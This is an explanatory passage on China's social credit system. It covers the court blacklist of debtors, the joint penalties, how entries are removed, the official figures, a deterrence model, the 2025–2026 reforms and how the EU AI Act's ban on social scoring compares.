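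The courts use a lot of automation. China Justice Observer reports that by December 2017 they had searched online for debtors' assets in 32 million cases and found 27 million vehicles. Software also sends blacklist entries to banks and agencies. But none of this requires AI, and a court still decides whom to list. Companies may soon face more automated judgment. In 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan for a comprehensive evaluation of every firm's credit status, and Backer (2026) expects automated systems to make some of the decisions.

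China's social credit records are therefore weak evidence about how well AI judges people, but much better evidence about what happens when everyone receives the same judgment of a person.

### How a debtor enters the court blacklist

The blacklist began in 2013 as a way to make people obey civil judgments, most of which concern money. The Supreme People's Court (2017) sets out the procedure in its rules on publishing the list:

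1. Somebody loses a case and does not do what the judgment requires. The court sends an enforcement notice that warns about the blacklist.
2. The creditor asks the court to list the debtor, and the court has 15 days to decide. It can also act without a request.
3. The court looks for one of six grounds. The debtor can pay but refuses, obstructs enforcement with forged evidence or threats, hides assets, fails to report property, breaks a spending restriction, or abandons a settlement without good reason.
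4. The court's president signs a decision that states the reasons. It takes effect immediately.
5. The court enters the debtor's name, sex, age, identity number and conduct in a public national database, and informs government departments, banks and credit bureaus.

Being too poor to pay is not one of the six grounds for listing a debtor. The court also may not use the first ground against a debtor whose frozen assets cover the debt. But a poor debtor who fails to file a property report can still be listed, because that ground does not depend on ability to pay.

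An entry is much harder to fake than a review on Amazon or a rating on a blockchain, since a court must issue a judgment and then make a second decision. Debtors mostly manipulate the system afterwards, by evading the penalties. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a debtor named Gu who moved money through his parents-in-law's bank cards, bought forbidden air and rail tickets, and went abroad 25 times. Gu was eventually convicted of a crime.

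### What other agencies then refuse

The *National Basic List of Punishments for Untrustworthiness* (National Development and Reform Commission, 2025) gives the current penalties. Listed debtors may not fly, travel in soft sleepers, take any seat on the fastest class of train, or travel first class on other high-speed trains. They may not spend heavily at starred hotels, nightclubs or golf courses, go on holiday, buy or luxuriously renovate a home, buy expensive insurance, or send their children to high-fee private schools. If the debtor is a company, the same limits apply to its legal representative and the people who control it.

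Other penalties affect work and income. China Daily (2016) reported that defaulters could not work in the financial sector or join the boards of state-owned companies, and that these bans had blocked more than 66,000 appointments. Defaulters also faced restrictions when applying for government subsidies.

Agencies combine their penalties by agreeing to act on one another's lists. One such agreement, the National Development and Reform Commission's *Memorandum on Joint Punishment in Domestic Services* (2018), covers firms and people who seriously break the rules on cleaning and care work in private homes. Its 28 participating bodies include the water ministry, the civil aviation authority and the national railway company.

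Unlike a discriminator in the donation game, a Chinese agency refuses people with bad records because it is instructed to, so cooperation does not depend on whether refusing benefits the agency. But an agency following instructions has little reason to check whether a record is correct.

### How a name comes off the list

A debtor who can pay but refuses stays on the list indefinitely. After they pay, the court has three working days to delete the entry. It must also do so if the two sides carry out a settlement, or if the creditor requests deletion and the court agrees.

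Entries on the other five grounds last two years, and the court can add one to three years for serious violence or several kinds of misconduct. Paying the debt does not automatically end such an entry, so a debtor who hid property can remain on the list after paying in full. The court may, however, delete the entry early.

Debtors who have no money left to pay with can also get off the list, but more slowly. The court must close the enforcement case, search for property at least twice and find none, and the creditor must have no useful leads. In Suzhou, the *Detailed Rules on Credit Repair for Listed Judgment Debtors* (2020) require six months between searches. The same rules are more lenient in other ways, generally letting debtors who have paid get all their entries hidden at once and letting full-time students who defaulted on campus loans apply for relief.

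A person the court listed by mistake can ask it for a correction. The court has 15 days to respond, and if it refuses, a higher court has another 15 days to decide an appeal. These deadlines are far shorter than the five years OQ waited for a ruling on her SCHUFA score. But the penalties continue in the meantime, so a person who wins on appeal may have been unable to fly or get a loan for more than a month.

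### What the official figures show

The list grew quickly. In early 2014, about three months after it went online, it had 55,920 names, and courts had removed 1,669 people who had complied, according to SCMP's *China's high court orders blanket ban to deny debt defaulters jobs*. In 2025 alone, courts added 2.34 million entries and restored debtors' credit 2.67 million times, according to the top court's figures, reported in Xi Danni's *Top Court Keeps Up Pressure on Trust-Breakers* (2026). Both figures count entries, so one person can appear more than once. Restorations had exceeded new entries for seven quarters in a row.

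The court also says that pressure from the penalties has led 18.85 million debtors to comply. In some cases the penalty clearly prompted the payment. China Daily's *Court blacklist derails debt defaulters* (2016) describes a businesswoman, Liang, who had almost forgotten a five-year-old dispute until the blacklist stopped her from travelling home. One of her employees deposited 400,000 yuan with the court the same day.

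But the total does not show how many people paid because of the list, since some would have paid anyway. Courts were also getting better at finding assets and freezing accounts. China Services Info's *Top court vows more pressure on defaulters* reports that the share of judgments obeyed voluntarily rose from 45% in 2015 to 57% in 2017, and attributes the rise to several measures, including the platform for finding property. To isolate the list's effect, researchers would need to compare similar debtors whom courts listed at different times for reasons unrelated to their willingness to pay.

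The recent decline in additions to the list, which fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade and again in 2025, is just as ambiguous. A senior court official, Shao Changmao, told Cao that it was a "positive signal" that enforcement and the credit system were working. But additions would also fall if courts had become more reluctant to list people. The number of restorations doesn't show how many debtors paid either, because the rules also allow removal when a debtor has nothing to seize.

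None of these figures include wrong listings. A 1% error rate would mean about 23,000 wrong entries among those added to the blacklist in 2025. The court admits that irregular enforcement is fairly common in some places and blames too many cases and too few staff. Chinese courts took on 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, according to the Supreme People's Court (2026). The court has begun a three-year campaign covering 27 stages of the enforcement process.

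### Points for good conduct in Rongcheng

The idea of a citizen score has some basis in a few cities. The best known is Rongcheng, on China's east coast. *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation* (2019) says it was counted among the system's main success stories. Under the rules that journalist Simina Mistreanu described in *Foreign Policy* in 2018, each resident started with 1,000 points. A traffic fine took away 5 points, a city award for something like a heroic act added 30, and drunk driving dropped a person straight to a C on a scale from A+++ to D. People with the best grades could rent bicycles without a deposit, pay less for heating and borrow on better terms.

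A small mistake does less harm in a running total than on a blacklist. One wrongful traffic fine lowers a Rongcheng resident's score by half a percent of its starting value, whereas one wrongful court entry brings the full set of penalties. Numerical reputations have this advantage in the theoretical models.

The total is also much less informative, because it adds up conduct that has little in common. A person with six traffic fines and one award has 1,000 points, the same as a person who has done nothing noteworthy. A bank can learn almost nothing from the total about whether either person will repay a loan. If volunteering earns points, some people will volunteer for the points, so the score becomes a poorer guide to their character.

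Scores like this were controversial in China too. Drinhausen and Brussee found that by 2022, pilot schemes that used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law requires had either ended or become voluntary. In late 2020, the State Council had told officials to record conduct as public credit information only on the basis of law or central policy, and to make penalties fit the offence (*Guiding Opinions on Further Improving the System of Constraints on Untrustworthiness*). Under these rules, a city can still record a conviction for drunk driving, but it can't create its own categories of untrustworthy conduct.

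### Whether penalties in many areas strengthen cooperation

Supporters of joint punishment often sum it up in a slogan, roughly "untrustworthy in one place, restricted everywhere". They argue that many penalties together will make a debtor pay even if he could ignore any one of them.

Suppose that refusing to pay saves a debtor D, and that a bad record costs k in each of n areas of life. Let q be the chance that the court lists someone who refuses, and m the chance that it wrongly lists someone who would comply. Paying is then the better choice when

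(q − m)nk > D.

The table uses a debt of 100,000 yuan, a cost of 10,000 yuan per area, q = 80% and m = 1%. The last column assumes that 10,000 people would comply and that the court wrongly lists 100 of them.

| Areas with penalties | Incentive to pay | Enough to deter refusal? | Total loss from wrong listings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,900 yuan | no | 1 million yuan |
| 13 | 102,700 yuan | yes | 13 million yuan |
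| 28 | 221,200 yuan | yes | 28 million yuan |

Supporters are right that combining penalties can make a useless threat effective. But each added area increases the harm from mistakes, while the benefit stops growing once the threat is large enough. Going from 13 areas to 28 doesn't change this debtor's decision and more than doubles what innocent people lose. Debts vary, so in a real population the extra penalties would deter some people with larger debts.

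Better information can make some of the severity unnecessary. If courts listed 95% of those who refuse, 11 areas would be enough. AI may be most useful here in tracing assets. A system that did this well would find more people who are hiding money and help courts recognise those who have none.

Penalties can't make people pay money they don't have, and some make it harder for them to earn it. For example, a debtor who owes 48,000 yuan and has 2,000 yuan left each month after living costs can clear the debt in two years. If the listing pushes them into a job that pays 1,500 yuan a month less, repayment takes eight years, which leaves the creditor worse off too.

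This is a reason to treat the penalties differently from one another. A ban on golf and starred hotels leaves most debtors able to earn, and a debtor who can't fly can still take a slower train. Bans on jobs, licences and credit are more likely to prevent repayment, the only act that would restore the debtor's reputation.

Combined penalties also spread errors, as a shared credit file does, because 28 bodies may all rely on one entry. After a court corrects the entry, every body that copied it has to update its own version, and Drinhausen and Brussee report continuing problems with data sharing between agencies.

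### Why many people approve and legal scholars object

Social credit systems seem popular in China. Genia Kostka (2019), in *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion*, surveyed 2,209 people online and found that 80% approved of them and 1% disapproved. Online samples leave out many poorer and older people, and some respondents may not want to criticise a government programme. Approval may also depend on how much people know about the systems. In an experiment by Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), Chinese students became less supportive after learning that the state could use the systems for repression.

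Creditors have good reasons to support the blacklist. When fewer than half of judgments are obeyed voluntarily, as in 2015, winning a case may be worth little. Many creditors are not rich. In 2025, courts recovered about 45.9 billion yuan in cases that included unpaid wages, child support and support for elderly parents, though they used several methods besides the blacklist.

Economists quoted in *System for Managing Lists of Seriously Untrustworthy Entities Introduced* (Ni, 2026) defend a similar list for finance. Dong Ximiao argues that penalties across agencies protect the market by making the consequences of serious misconduct much more severe. Lou Feipeng adds that a written list replaces uneven punishments with one standard.

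Ding (2023), in *"Moral Conviction" plus "Joint Sanctions"*, sees the blacklist as a substitute for courts that fail to enforce their own judgments. Ding wants to abolish joint sanctions because the law already provides penalties for disobeying a court, so the sanctions are likely to punish people twice. Chen (2024), in *Disregarding Blameworthiness, Prioritizing Deterrence*, objects that many social credit penalties ignore whether a person is to blame and whether the punishment fits the act. Chen finds that these faults persisted after the reforms of 2020, and doubts that more legislation would fix them as long as the penalties depend on something as vague as "trustworthiness".

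The court's own language partly supports Chen. In 2026 it promised to distinguish better between debtors who evade judgments and those who are "honest but unfortunate", which suggests the existing list had not always done so. Ding's objection is harder to settle because the official figures don't show how many debtors would pay if courts relied only on seizing assets.

### New rules in 2025 and 2026

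In March 2025, China's leadership published a guideline with 23 measures for improving the social credit system, according to gov.cn. That month, the National Development and Reform Commission also issued its updated list of penalties, which allows 14 types. Public bodies may go beyond the list or create a new blacklist only if a law or central policy authorizes it.

This limits improvisation by public bodies more than it limits the system as a whole. The accompanying catalogue still contains about 40 lists of seriously untrustworthy people and firms, in areas from tax fraud to earthquake safety assessments. The 14 types also include letting banks and other businesses consult the records and draw their own conclusions. The cap applies only to public bodies, so a company can refuse everyone with a bad entry, including people whom officials would not penalize.

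| In force | Record | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Central bank's credit register | Hides small debts that borrowers have repaid |
| April 2026 | Public credit records | National procedure for restoring credit |
| October 2026 | Financial regulator's new blacklist | Covers serious cases only, requires notice and a hearing of the person's defence, allows early removal after a year |
| December 2026 | Statistics bureau's blacklist of firms | Stays public for one to three years instead of one, but no longer names the firm's representative |

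The central bank's relief covered overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan each (about $1,400) from 2020 to 2025. Borrowers who repaid in full by 31 March 2026 no longer have these debts on their credit reports, and did not have to apply. Lenders lose some information, as they did when Chile deleted records, but only about people who eventually paid. Caixin's *The Next Stage for China's Credit Reporting* (2026) credits the policy with bringing credit repair to wide public attention, and argues that ordinary people now most need help understanding their reports and correcting errors.

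The national procedure took effect on 1 April 2026. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* describes it as a way for companies to get negative entries removed. In Beijing, 285,000 businesses completed credit repair in the first half of the year, according to China News Service's *285,000 Beijing Businesses Complete Credit Repair in First Half* (2026).

A credit record can remain on file after it is repaired. According to Economic Daily's *No Easy Way to Repair Credit* (2026), proper repair only changes the record's status from "not repaired" to "repaired". A careful lender could use that history fairly by giving a repaired record less weight. But an employer who rejects anyone with an entry would treat both labels the same, so the person would have gained little by making amends.

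One of the reforms is stricter on firms with bad records. Firms on the statistics blacklist must now wait a year, instead of six months, before applying to have their credit repaired. In *Revised Rules on Firms That Seriously Falsify Statistics* (Jiang, 2026), the law professor Liu Junhai defends the longer wait because firms could otherwise profit from an offence and quickly clear their name. Chen Xuguang, a lawyer, says that a firm restructuring after insolvency may need its credit back to survive.

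Having several separate systems makes it harder for people to repair their records. Caixin's *Can "Credit China" Cure Every Credit Problem?* (2026) warns that people confuse public credit records, bank credit, court blacklists and ratings on internet platforms, and so apply to the wrong office. Some then pay fraudulent agents who promise to clean their records, even though official repair should be free.

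### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act has prohibited some social scoring since February 2025. The ban applies when somebody uses an AI system to evaluate people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to either of two kinds of harm:

- bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from
- bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

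The Commission's first draft covered only public authorities, but the final law also covers private companies. A city would probably break the law if it used AI to score people on traffic fines and volunteering, then refused public housing to those with low scores. A company could also break it by using a Sesame Credit score based on shopping habits to deny people an unrelated service.

The Act still allows evaluations for a specific, lawful purpose. A bank may use AI to estimate from someone's loan history whether they will repay, although the Act classifies this as high-risk and sets requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. The ban protects only people, so it does not cover ratings of companies or AI agents.

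The Chinese court blacklist would probably fall outside the Act as well, because a court makes the decision under written criteria, and the Act does not treat software that only follows rules written by people as AI. The blacklist does let a verdict about a debt affect travel, housing and schooling, which is the kind of spread across settings that the Act is meant to prevent. A European authority that ran such a blacklist would instead be subject to data protection and human rights law.
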